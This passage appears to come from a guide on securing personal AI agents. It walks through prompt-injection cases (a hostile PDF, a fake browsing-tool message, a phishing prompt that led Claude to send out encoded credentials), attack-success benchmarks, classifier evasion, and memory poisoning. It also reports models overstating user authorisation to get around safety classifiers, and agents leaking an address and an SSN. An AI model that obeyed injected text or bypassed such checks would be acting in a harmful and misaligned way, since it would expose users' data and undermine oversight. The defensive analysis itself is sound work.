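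Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, some as attackers. One agent refused to give out a social security number contained in an email, but when the same person asked it to forward the whole email, it sent it with the number included. The exchange involved no hidden text. The agent had evidently learned to be careful with the number but didn't apply that caution to an email containing it. A limit on recipients would have blocked the forwarded email however the request was worded.

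Both are demonstrations on systems from early 2026, and newer models may well handle these particular requests better. Neither shows how often an agent with a real inbox would fail.

### Draft-only access

The simplest restriction is to let the agent draft emails but leave sending to the user. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a connector that works this way. The connector can create drafts but doesn't request the Microsoft permission needed to send them, because the company wants sending to be a deliberate act by the user in Outlook. If a hostile email causes the model to try to send something, Microsoft's servers will reject the request.

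The connector still holds `Mail.ReadWrite`, which includes deletion. A misled model can't delete anything if the connector offers no tool for it, but an attacker who broke into the connector could. In Gmail, the permission to create drafts also allows sending, so the developer has to rely on the tool list to prevent sending as well. Limiting the tool list works only if the agent can't reach the token. Otherwise, the model may be able to use the token directly through a shell.

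Opening and sending perhaps a dozen drafts takes Ana a few minutes each month, and reminders that the agent writes overnight wait until morning. She can catch ordinary mistakes, such as a demand for money already paid, but only if she reads the drafts before sending them. For someone who wants an agent to answer two hundred customer emails a day, having to send each draft by hand would remove most of the agent's usefulness, and they would probably stop reading the drafts within a week.

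### Limits on recipients

A recipient limit lets the agent send email by itself, but only to approved addresses. Ana could approve her clients' billing addresses, and the connector would refuse to send to any others. She would have to update the list whenever she gained a client or a client's billing address changed. For routine reminders, this seems a better tradeoff than draft-only access because she gives up very little automation.

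A rule that lets the agent reply only to people who have written to Ana wouldn't stop the thief in the example, who has written to her. A rule based on her contacts fails if the agent can add contacts. The list of allowed recipients has to be stored where the agent can't change it, and the connector has to check copied recipients and calendar guests too.

Even when the agent emails only approved addresses, it might send one client's prices to another, or a thief might control a client's mailbox. A stricter connector could tie each invoice to the client named in Ana's records and attach it only to emails to that client. This would prevent most mix-ups, but someone would have to keep the records correct, and the connector would be too specialized to use for the rest of her correspondence.

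### A separate reader for untrusted mail

A developer can also keep strangers' text away from the model that has the tools. A second model with no tools reads each email and fills in a fixed form, for example with the invoice number, the amount, the date and whether the client disputes the bill. Ordinary code checks that the amount is a number and the date is a date. The main agent receives only the completed form and decides whether a reminder is due.

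The thief's PDF can still mislead the reader, perhaps into reporting an unpaid invoice as paid. But the reader can't pass on an instruction to search for bank letters, because the form has no field for one. Adding a free-text "summary" field would remove most of this protection, since the reader could copy the hostile instructions into it. The form is also a safer source for the agent's memory than the email itself, whose text could influence later sessions.

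The form makes the agent less flexible. When a client disputes a line item, the form can record that there is a dispute but not the client's reasons, so Ana has to read the email herself. The agent also can't act on a reasonable request in the text, such as a request to send invoices earlier in the month.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, measured this loss of capability for a more elaborate version called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, extracts data from emails and documents. The software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every action. On a benchmark that includes email and calendar tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with guaranteed protection under its policies, compared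 with 84% for an undefended system.

A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the benchmark consists of well-defined tasks, and someone has to write the policies. The design is weakest when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, because the program can't be planned in advance. It works well for matching invoices because Ana knows beforehand which facts she needs from each message. The few messages that don't fit the form are probably ones she should read anyway.

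## Approval prompts and standing permissions

When Ana opens a draft and sends it herself, she approves one email whose text and recipient she can see. An approval prompt is meant to give her the same control without her having to open her inbox. The software holds a tool call until she accepts or refuses it. Her control depends on what the prompt shows, how long her answer stays in force and how many other prompts she has answered that day.

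### What a prompt has to show

Suppose the agent wants to send a reminder with an invoice attached. A prompt that reads "Allow access to Gmail?" tells Ana almost nothing, because by accepting she might allow one reminder or every email the agent will ever write. A useful prompt shows:

- the action, here sending an email rather than saving a draft;
- the recipient's full address and anyone copied, since a thief can use a client's display name;
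- the data, meaning the whole text and the attached file;
- the duration, which could be this email only or later ones too.

The prompt also has to describe the action accurately. If the model writes the description, a hijacked model can present the theft of Ana's bank letters as a routine reminder. Software outside the agent's control should build the prompt from the tool call. Muse, whose prompts bypass the conversation, also has a checkout detector. According to Liu and colleagues, it triggers a prompt showing the exact amount whenever the agent is about to use a stored payment card.

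A careless or hijacked agent could still change the email after Ana has accepted it. Course slides from UT Austin outline a remedy that ties each approval to a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content. The slides apply it to a database change that nobody had seen in its exact form before it ran. For Ana's reminder, it could work like this:

1. The agent prepares the complete email but has no means of sending it.
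2. Separate software computes a digest of the recipients, text and attachment, and shows Ana the same content.
3. If she approves, the software records her approval together with the digest.
4. Just before sending, it computes the digest again. If a single character has changed, the approval no longer applies. The software also rechecks the circumstances, such as whether the client has paid in the meantime.
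5. Afterwards it saves a receipt based on the email provider's records, so that Ana doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it sent.

All of this assumes that Ana can judge what she sees. She can recognise a client's address and an amount of money, but she probably can't assess a shell command, which is why Anthropic gave Cowork a VM.

### How long a permission lasts

Liu and colleagues list five durations for permissions in Muse. The examples show what each might mean for Ana.

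| Duration | What Ana might allow | When it ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | Send this reminder | After one email | Many prompts |
| Per session | Read bank notifications during this session | When the session ends | The agent may read something hostile halfway through |
| Per task | Email clients about March invoices | When the agent finishes the March invoices | Something has to decide which emails belong to the task |
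| Time-limited | Create calendar entries until midnight | At midnight | It covers unrelated work in the same period |
| Standing | Read the invoice folder | When Ana revokes it | She may forget that she granted it |

A per-session permission could be especially confusing in Muse, because the app presents one long conversation and an owner may not know when a session has ended.

How much a permission allows depends on its scope as well as its duration. "Always send invoices to this client's billing address" is a standing permission, but it allows much less than "send any email for the next hour". According to Axios, Muse's owners can grant reading and writing separately and limit a permission to one service or transaction. Liu and colleagues argue that owners should be able to state the scope of any permission in a sentence, and should have a list where they can read and revoke what they have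 granted. They also argue that software should never remember approval for a payment or a password, no matter how often the owner chooses "always".

Microsoft favours permissions that the system grants for one task and that expire when the task ends. This works well for matching invoices, which has a clear end, but much less well for an agent that watches the inbox all year, because that task never finishes and the permission becomes a standing one.

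Cowork depends more on limits that the user sets in advance. When Ana connects a folder in read-write mode, she permits every later edit inside it, so the agent doesn't need to ask about each file. In computer use, she approves each application as a whole, so if she lets Claude use an accounting program, the same approval covers looking up an invoice and deleting one.

### Rules and checks in dots

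OpenAI gives dots built-in rules for when to act independently and when to ask. Owners can write custom rules that require approval for further actions, and they manage access to each app through ChatGPT's existing controls, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Changing a password or permanently deleting data requires explicit consent, as Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports.

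The Tom's Guide article *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests instructions for common cases where an agent might infer something its owner didn't say. Under one, the dot must never send a message until the owner has approved its exact wording and recipients, and approving one message doesn't cover the next. Another defines a budget as a spending limit, so that a dot given $100 for a coffee maker doesn't take that as permission to buy one.

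The same guide warns that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict a dot's access. If Ana tells a dot to ignore her medical correspondence, the dot can still open it unless she disconnects the mailbox. Written rules work well for preferences, such as which clients deserve a gentle tone, but they are poor protection for anything she couldn't bear to lose.

OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that further safeguards pause or stop a dot's work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. A separate check is useful when a dot has misunderstood what it is authorised to do, because the same model may well repeat the mistake when reviewing its own work.

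OpenAI found this kind of misunderstanding when it tested dots on series of tasks in which their authorization changed partway through, as it would if Ana first let a dot chase late payers and then told it to leave one of them alone. Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf* reports some moderate-severity scope violations in these tests, but no severe breaches or data theft. Separate attack tests showed that dots needed to improve how they seek confirmation.

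Some steps require the owner in person. A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet needs both approval and biometric verification, such as a fingerprint, which the agent can't supply. With Muse, the owner enters passwords in a separate secure form. These steps prove that someone is present, though a person can touch a fingerprint sensor without reading the amount. They also don't cover every purchase. A dot can make approved purchases outside ChatGPT Wallet with a card already saved on a shop's website, so Tom's Guide recommends one spending rule for every payment method.

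### Why 93% approval is not an error rate

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. It also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. The security company WorkOS takes the 93% figure as proof that approval prompts fail, because prompts approved that often only slow the agent down.

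A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests they approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and two users each approve 930 and refuse 70. The first user reads every request and refuses all five harmful ones, along with 65 that were harmless but not what she wanted. The second clicks without reading and refuses 70 at random, so he has only a 7% chance of stopping any given harmful request and stops an average of 0.35 of the five.

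If nearly all of an agent's requests are sensible, careful users should approve nearly all of them. To measure how well prompts work, researchers would have to mix in requests they know are harmful and count how many users refuse. The 93% approval rate doesn't measure this, though it does show how little practice users get at refusing. Someone who has correctly accepted the last thirty prompts has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

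The figure also comes from Claude Code, whose average user is a developer, so it may not apply to Ana. She would have to approve fewer commands she doesn't understand and more emails to people she knows. She might read the emails more carefully, or trust the agent sooner because its drafts look fine.

### Attention and the number of prompts

A prompt prevents harm only if the harmful action triggers it, the user reads it and the user recognises the problem. The chance of catching a harmful request is therefore the product of those chances:

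chance caught = chance of a prompt × chance of reading it × chance of recognising the harm

Suppose Ana reads at most ten approval prompts a day carefully, approves the rest without reading them properly, and recognises 80% of the harmful requests she reads carefully. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's process sandbox did reduce prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

| Situation | Prompts a day | Harmful action triggers a prompt | Ana reads it | Chance caught |
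|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about everything | 100 | 100% | 10% | 8% |
| A sandbox removes 84 prompts about harmless actions | 16 | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |
| The same cut also removes some prompts about harmful actions | 16 | 60% | 62.5% | 30% |
| Broad standing permissions remove nearly all prompts | 4 | 30% | 100% | 24% |

Cutting unnecessary prompts makes Ana about six times as likely to catch the harmful one. But the benefit shrinks if the cut also removes prompts she needed. In the last row, she reads every prompt but is still less likely to catch a harmful action than with 16 prompts, because most harmful actions no longer trigger a prompt.

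A sandbox and a standing permission can therefore reduce prompts by the same amount but carry very different risks. A script that a sandbox blocks from using the network doesn't need a prompt, because it can't send anything out. If Ana instead chooses "always allow" for network access, the prompt also disappears, but the script can still send her files over the network.

Even a 50% chance of catching each malicious request is little protection against a persistent attacker. If an attacker gets three requests in front of Ana and her chance of catching each is independent, at least one gets through 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice, she might stop the agent altogether once she catches one, which would help considerably.

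Experienced users seem to have adapted to the volume of approval prompts by letting the agent proceed and stepping in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's usage data, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working.

This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits code, since a programmer can watch the edits and undo a bad one. It works badly for email, because nobody can take back a sent message. Interrupting also requires the user to watch the agent and understand what it is doing. Anthropic expects both to become harder as models write more ambitious commands and several agents work at once.

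### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a keyboard. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night and received the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb knew nothing about the sale.

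Robb at first said that he had never approved any of this. After going through the records with Meta's team, he found that he had let Muse send messages to interested buyers, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse had offered him a one-time or a permanent permission, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had entered himself. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Muse sent the address to "everyone that gave me an offer". Robb had expected the agent to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

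Meta reviewed the case, found no breach of the privacy settings, and promised to explain the scope of permissions more clearly. So the permission system apparently worked as Robb had configured it, but a stranger still came to his door without his knowledge.

Robb had supplied all the information that a good prompt would have shown him. But he typed the address and chose the duration at different moments, and nothing made him consider the combined effect of sharing his home address with every bidder from then on. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reports that when Robb asked, Muse said it had wrongly treated the pickup address and the permission for automatic replies as permission to share the address. An agent's explanation of its own permissions is weak evidence, but this one fits what Robb found in the records.

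Robb reviews technology for a living and was deliberately testing the agent. If he misunderstood the choice, even through careless reading, plenty of people with less experience and less interest in settings will too, though one case isn't enough to estimate how many.

Informed consent seems realistic for a one-time permission, because the person can see the message and knows the situation. With a standing permission, they agree to messages that nobody has written yet, to people who haven't made contact. This is sensible only if the permission is narrow enough for them to accept the worst thing it covers. "Always answer questions about the keyboard's condition" is narrow enough, since the worst result is a wrong answer. "Always send messages to buyers" is too broad, and clearer wording alone would not have changed that.

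A better design would have split the permission. Muse could have answered routine questions alone and asked Robb twice for each sale, once before accepting the price and once before giving that buyer the address. Two taps per sale is little effort, and Robb would have known who was coming to the house.

Withdrawing a permission is less reliable than refusing it. Politis reports that after Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and had friends test it, Muse gave the address to five more people. If the standing permission was still in force, his instruction would work only if the model followed it. Revoking the permission in the settings would have been safer, but it could not have taken the address back from people who already had it.

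Muse also made a mistake unrelated to consent. While handling a different item, it suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged. A prompt before each accepted offer would have given Robb a chance to catch this, but ordinary code that rejects any price below the minimum would have prevented it every time.

The buyer hadn't agreed to deal with an agent and couldn't reliably tell which messages came from software. Robb suggested labelling the agent's messages "Sent By Muse". A label wouldn't have protected the address, but it might have made the buyer less confident that somebody was home.

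### Asking often, asking rarely and automatic approval

Mistral, a French AI company, favors frequent approval prompts. Its agent Work stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. This rule is easy to understand and remember, and it gives users a chance to catch errors that no sandbox can detect, such as a demand for money already paid.

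Mistral's rule could produce 42 prompts for one monthly task if Ana's agent sends twelve reminders and adds thirty due dates to her calendar. The software could group the reminders on one screen to save clicks, but she might check the first three and skim the others. The rule is probably the best available for a few important messages a week, but it encourages the habits that Anthropic describes when an agent works all day.

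Microsoft argues that letting an agent work freely inside firm limits enforced by other software, with a person brought in only at selected points, is safer than having the most approval gates. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container for Claude Code based on the same principle, which lets the agent run unattended without asking about each action. Meta executives told Axios that frequent prompts can lead people to approve requests reflexively, so Muse asks about more sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk ones that the owner has already authorised.

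This approach is clearly better for reading files and running calculations, where a boundary can prevent most of the harm, but it helps less with email. It also makes the choice of exemptions very important. Programmers often keep a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. Another set of slides from UT Austin advises adding entries one at a time, when a prompt has become annoying and the user can say why skipping it is safe. Exempting the whole shell removes the prompt for every command, and a list of forbidden commands can't make up for this because it blocks only the commands it matches.

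A developer can also have a model review actions instead of the user. A model doesn't tire, so its reviews stay consistent over many requests. Claude Code's auto mode approves actions that a classifier considers safe, and Anthropic says it prevents about 83% of overeager behaviour. OpenAI lists automatic review among the controls on persistent agents that it runs itself.

Auto mode's classifier may misjudge what the user has agreed to. Anthropic, quoted by WorkOS, explains that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the user consented to the possible damage. In Robb's case, such a system would have found a genuine "Allow Always" in the records and an address that the owner had entered for buyers, so it might well have let the message through. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on running with no permission checks, but "arguably a regression"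 from careful manual review of high-stakes systems.

Switching to automatic approval reduces protection for someone who reads every prompt, but almost certainly increases it for someone who clicks through a hundred a day without reading them. For most owners, it is sensible to rely on enforced limits for reading and calculation, use a classifier for small actions that are easy to reverse, and save prompts for actions that spend money, disclose something private or make a commitment to another person on the owner's behalf.

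In Ana's case, the agent could match invoices and fill in its own calendar without asking. It could show her each month's reminders together, with full amounts and addresses. A message to a new address, or one that contains her bank details, would need its own prompt with no "always" button. If she is asleep when the prompt arrives, the software should hold the message until she answers, because a reminder to a client who is already three weeks late isn't urgent enough to send overnight.

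## Classifiers and training against injected instructions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of a person. Developers also use classifiers earlier in the agent loop, on the text that reaches the model, and train the model to resist instructions from strangers. These defences are most useful against harmful actions that enforced limits allow. If Ana's agent is allowed to email her clients, no sandbox will stop it from sending one of them a fraudulent payment request, but a classifier might.

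### Four places to check

A classifier takes in text and returns a label or a score. If the score is above a threshold, ordinary code withholds the text, stops the action or alerts someone. Suppose a thief has sent Ana a PDF that looks like proof of payment but contains hidden instructions to find her bank letters and send them out. Her agent's developers could check for this kind of attack at four points.

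| Point in the loop | What the classifier receives | What it might flag | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Her message and anything she pastes or attaches | A pasted prompt that asks for passwords | A hostile step among routine ones |
| A tool result, before the model receives it | The text of the email, PDF or web page | The hidden instructions in the PDF | A polite request to use a new bank account |
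| The model's output | The reply, and sometimes the written reasoning | A plan to search for bank letters | A plan that the model doesn't write down |
| A proposed action | The tool call, often with Ana's request for comparison | An email with bank letters to an unknown address | A reminder to the right client for the wrong amount |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also describes classifiers that work on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

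In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results before the model receives them. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do the inspection, since it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. The check adds some delay, but checking afterwards is much less useful because once a hostile email has led the agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

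Anthropic also warns that if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's summary more than the web page it summarizes, hostile text from that page can gain trust by passing through the sub-agent.

What a classifier catches depends on what its developers ask it to detect. *Canary*, from GitHub Next, a research group at the code-sharing site GitHub, describes a suspicious change to a software package. The change includes a passage telling any AI assistant not to mention a certain update, and a setting that makes the package run a script during installation. A check for prompt injection should flag the passage, while a check for malicious packages should flag the setting, whatever the text around it claims. In Ana's inbox, an injection check could let through an email with false bank details because the email contains no instructions to the agent.

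### Muse's classifiers run outside the agent's container

Muse's classifiers run on the host side of each owner's VM, alongside the other protective services. Sheasha writes that they are independent of the main model and check for prompt injection and other threats.

The agent's container handles web pages, emails and files from strangers, so Meta has to plan for hostile code running there. If the classifiers ran in the container, that code could switch them off, or feed them harmless text while the model received something else. They run on the host instead, so they keep working even after an attacker takes over the agent's programs.

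This arrangement doesn't cover attacks that bypass the model. According to Fadilpašić, NebuSec's hostile web page exploited Muse's browser to run code in the container. A classifier that checks the model's requests and responses may therefore have had nothing to flag. Once the researchers had root on the VM, they presumably controlled the classifiers too.

### What training adds

Developers can train a model to resist injection by giving it many tasks in which an email or web page contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it when it finishes the user's task and ignores the planted instruction. The Frontier Model Forum suggests training against simulated attackers that probe for weaknesses. Some developers also teach the model an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority for when the developer's rules conflict with instructions from users or outsiders.

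A trained model has an advantage over a classifier that checks only the email. The model also has Ana's request in its context, so it can learn that a search for bank letters has nothing to do with matching invoices. It can also resist a hostile email that a classifier has let through.

A model trained to resist injected instructions must still recognise legitimate requests. If it ignored every instruction in an email, it would also ignore a client who wants reminders sent to the accounts department. Attackers can disguise their instructions as such requests. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI said in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude commands to override earlier instructions. OpenAI advised developers to design agents so that a successful manipulation does little damage.

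### Results on injection benchmarks

According to Anthropic's figures from spring 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The figures come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan maintains with the UK AI Security Institute. *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on the company, describes the benchmark as 19 scenarios that test indirect prompt injection.

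Other results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports on tests of Opus 4.6 from February, and Digital Applied (2026) reports on coding tests of two later models.

| Model | Task | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
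| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but usually failed to in another. When it operated a screen, the safeguards cut the final attack success rate by only about a quarter. This is another reason for Ana to export a file from her accounting program instead of letting an agent operate the program.

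Newer models resist injected instructions better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, calls that model the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. In these tests, as in ordinary use, the older Opus 4.8 can answer a request that a classifier blocks, so the results reflect the model and its safeguards together.

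The same card reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This weakness matters for email, where a thief can claim to be Ana's accountant.

All these figures are for Anthropic's models, so they can't be assumed to hold for Muse or dots. Shared tests may eventually make it easier to compare models from different companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in the US and UK, report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection.

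### From one attempt to a hundred

If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and no attempt affected another, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure for Opus 4.7 is 5–6%. Rounding could explain the gap, because Anthropic gives the first number only as "roughly 0.1%", and a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%.

The weaknesses may also be concentrated in a few targets. Suppose attacks never succeed against 92 of every 100 targets, but succeed against the other eight on one attempt in 80. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each target, each weak one has a 72% chance of having been compromised at least once, so the attacker has compromised about 5.7% of all targets. Attackers can improve their chances by learning from each failure, but here that evidently didn't raise the total above 9.5%.

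Claude Mythos Preview had the same 0.1% rate on single attempts but stayed near zero after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, notes on that model's test results. Two models with the same single-attempt rate can therefore differ a lot against an attacker who keeps trying.

An attacker can also send the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic's system card points out. At a 0.1% success rate, one attempt would succeed on average. But if most of the recipients use the same model, their results won't be independent, and an email that exploits a weakness in that model could work on many of them.

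Unreliable attacks deserve attention for the same reason. OpenAI's bounty programme for safety problems accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time, which makes reports easier to check. But an attack that works one time in 20 would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### Auto mode and the phished employee

Also as of spring 2026, auto mode detected about 83% of *overeager* actions, which go beyond what the user intended. The 17% it missed can't be compared with the 0.1% for injection, because it is a share of the overeager actions the model had already proposed. If an agent proposed one such action in every 1,000 tasks, auto mode would let one through in about every 6,000 tasks.

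Willison describes a case from August 2026 in which auto mode's classifier allowed a command that started a malicious program. When Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, the classifier blocked that command. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the hostile website.

An injected instruction is even harder for a classifier to detect when the user passes it on. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee ran a prompt from an email, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The email looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator ("can you run this for me?"), and the prompt included an instruction to encode the credentials before sending them.

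Anthropic's model-level defences rely largely on checking whether an action fits what the user wants, and here the action matched the user's request perfectly. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Developers could train a classifier to flag any transfer of credentials, no matter who asks for it. That might have caught some of the 24 thefts, but encoding makes credentials harder to recognise, and programmers sometimes have good reasons to move them. An egress control would have blocked the transfers without judging anyone's intentions.

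The prompt nearly caused a second problem when the team shared it on Slack for discussion. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so an attack that had needed a person to paste it could now reach agents directly. The team added a *canary string*, distinctive text that would reveal whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

### The web page that imitated Muse's browsing tool

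In the Muse attack that earned $90,000, a web page imitated Muse's own browsing tool to deceive the model about where a message came from. Meta responded by improving its classifiers, and eWEEK reports that they now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it. According to eWEEK, Meta has not published an independent check or a false-positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged).

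Catching all 100 variations is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how Meta chose them. They presumably all derive from one attack, and the next attacker may try something quite different. If they were instead a random sample of future attacks, Meta could be 95% confident that the classifiers miss fewer than about 3% of such attacks. The false-positive rate also matters, because a classifier that flagged every web page would catch all 100 variations too.

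A more lasting fix would limit what a fake message can do. The agent loop can record whether text came from the browsing tool or from a web page, even when the two look alike. eWEEK recommends that developers prevent web content from authorising sensitive actions and require confirmation for consequential ones. If ordinary code enforced these rules, a fake message could still mislead Muse about a page's contents, but it couldn't authorise a purchase.

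### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose Ana's agent reads 10,000 emails a year and five of them contain an attack. If the classifier catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, it will flag about four attacks and 100 harmless emails that year.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hostile emails | 4 | 1 |
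| 9,995 harmless emails | about 100 | about 9,895 |

Ana gets about two alarms a week, and only one in 26 is real. She will soon expect each one to be false, much as people do with approval prompts. One hostile email also gets through without an alarm.

These numbers are invented, but the error rates are realistic for a related task. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way to detect people who misuse Claude. After each response, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

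If developers reduced the false-positive rate of Ana's classifier to 0.1% and it still caught four attacks, she would get only ten false alarms a year, and almost 30% of her alarms would be real. But without improving the classifier itself, they would have to raise its alarm threshold, which would probably make it miss more attacks.

Checking actions produces fewer false alarms than checking emails, because there are fewer actions. Suppose the agent sends 300 legitimate emails a year, and the model resists four of the five attacks without help. A check on outgoing mail with the original error rates would raise about three false alarms a year and have an 80% chance of catching the one theft. Because this check is the last chance to stop the theft, it makes sense to check incoming mail too.

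False alarms do less harm if the software's response to an alarm causes little disruption. The software could process a flagged email in a separate session without access to sending tools or the rest of the inbox. This would slightly inconvenience Ana on about 100 harmless emails a year, but nobody would have to decide which alarms were real.

Leaving the decision to the user is riskier. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* describes a flaw in Muse that could have exposed a user's private emails and files. The attacker had to get the user to ask Muse to process a link to a hostile page, and then to select "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta has since made its warnings about malicious sites clearer and more prominent, which should help if users don't get many of them about harmless sites.

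Developers can sometimes cut false alarms sharply. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing, classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests triggered about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. The result doesn't cover injection, but it suggests that developers can reduce today's error rates.

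### Whether a classifier can count as a boundary

Vendors of injection filters often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. Zuplo's *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (2026) quotes Willison's reply that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker who can keep trying will look for the 5% that the filter misses. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone, and Anthropic concludes that protection in the model layer isn't enough by itself.

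A classifier isn't a boundary, because its decision depends on how an attacker words an email, and a boundary should hold whatever the wording. Models can also get around classifiers without any attacker. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these and similar cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

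Enforced boundaries fail too, as SharedRoot and NebuSec's attack on Muse showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal settings where they use tools. However, engineers can repair a flaw in a boundary once someone finds it, while a classifier will miss some attacks even when it works as designed.

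To decide where a classifier is enough, developers can assume that it will miss an attack and consider the consequences. If a miss would expose Ana's bank letters, she needs a limit on what the agent can read or where it can send what it reads. If a miss would result in an oddly worded reminder to a client, a classifier is probably adequate. A fraudulent payment request to an approved client could be costly, but a limit on recipients wouldn't stop it. If Ana doesn't want to read every reminder herself, a classifier may be the best check available.

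## How persistent memory works and how it is poisoned

The model usually accepts what it finds in the agent's notes, so an attacker who gets a single line into them can affect sessions long after the hostile email is gone. For example, if the agent copied a wrong bank account number from its notes into a reminder, a classifier that checks outgoing mail would probably pass it, because the client and the amount would be right and Ana would have asked for the reminder.

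### What survives a session

A language model doesn't learn anything about Ana just from talking to her. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk. OpenClaw saves most of this as plain text files in a folder called the workspace, where owners and researchers can read them.

| Kind of state | Where OpenClaw keeps it | How it gets back to the model |
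|---|---|---|
| Instructions and identity | `AGENTS.md` (working rules), `SOUL.md` (persona and limits), `IDENTITY.md` (name and style) | Loads at the start of a session |
| User profile | `USER.md` | Loads at the start of a session |
| Long-term memory | `MEMORY.md` | Loads at the start of a session |
| Daily notes | One or more dated files per day | Today's and yesterday's load when the owner starts a new session; the model can search for older ones |
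| Searchable memory bank | An index of the notes and, if the owner turns this on, of past conversations | Only when a search finds it |
| Skills | A folder of instructions and scripts | The model reads the instructions; scripts can run without the model reading them |
| Scheduled tasks | `HEARTBEAT.md` in earlier versions, separate jobs in newer ones | Loads when a scheduled run starts |

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts this state into capability, identity and knowledge. Capability is what the agent can do, meaning its skills. Identity is how it behaves and whom it trusts, including the user profile and instruction files. Knowledge is what it has learned, which OpenClaw keeps mainly in `MEMORY.md`. Identity and knowledge affect the agent only through text that the model reads, but a skill can contain code that runs directly on the computer.

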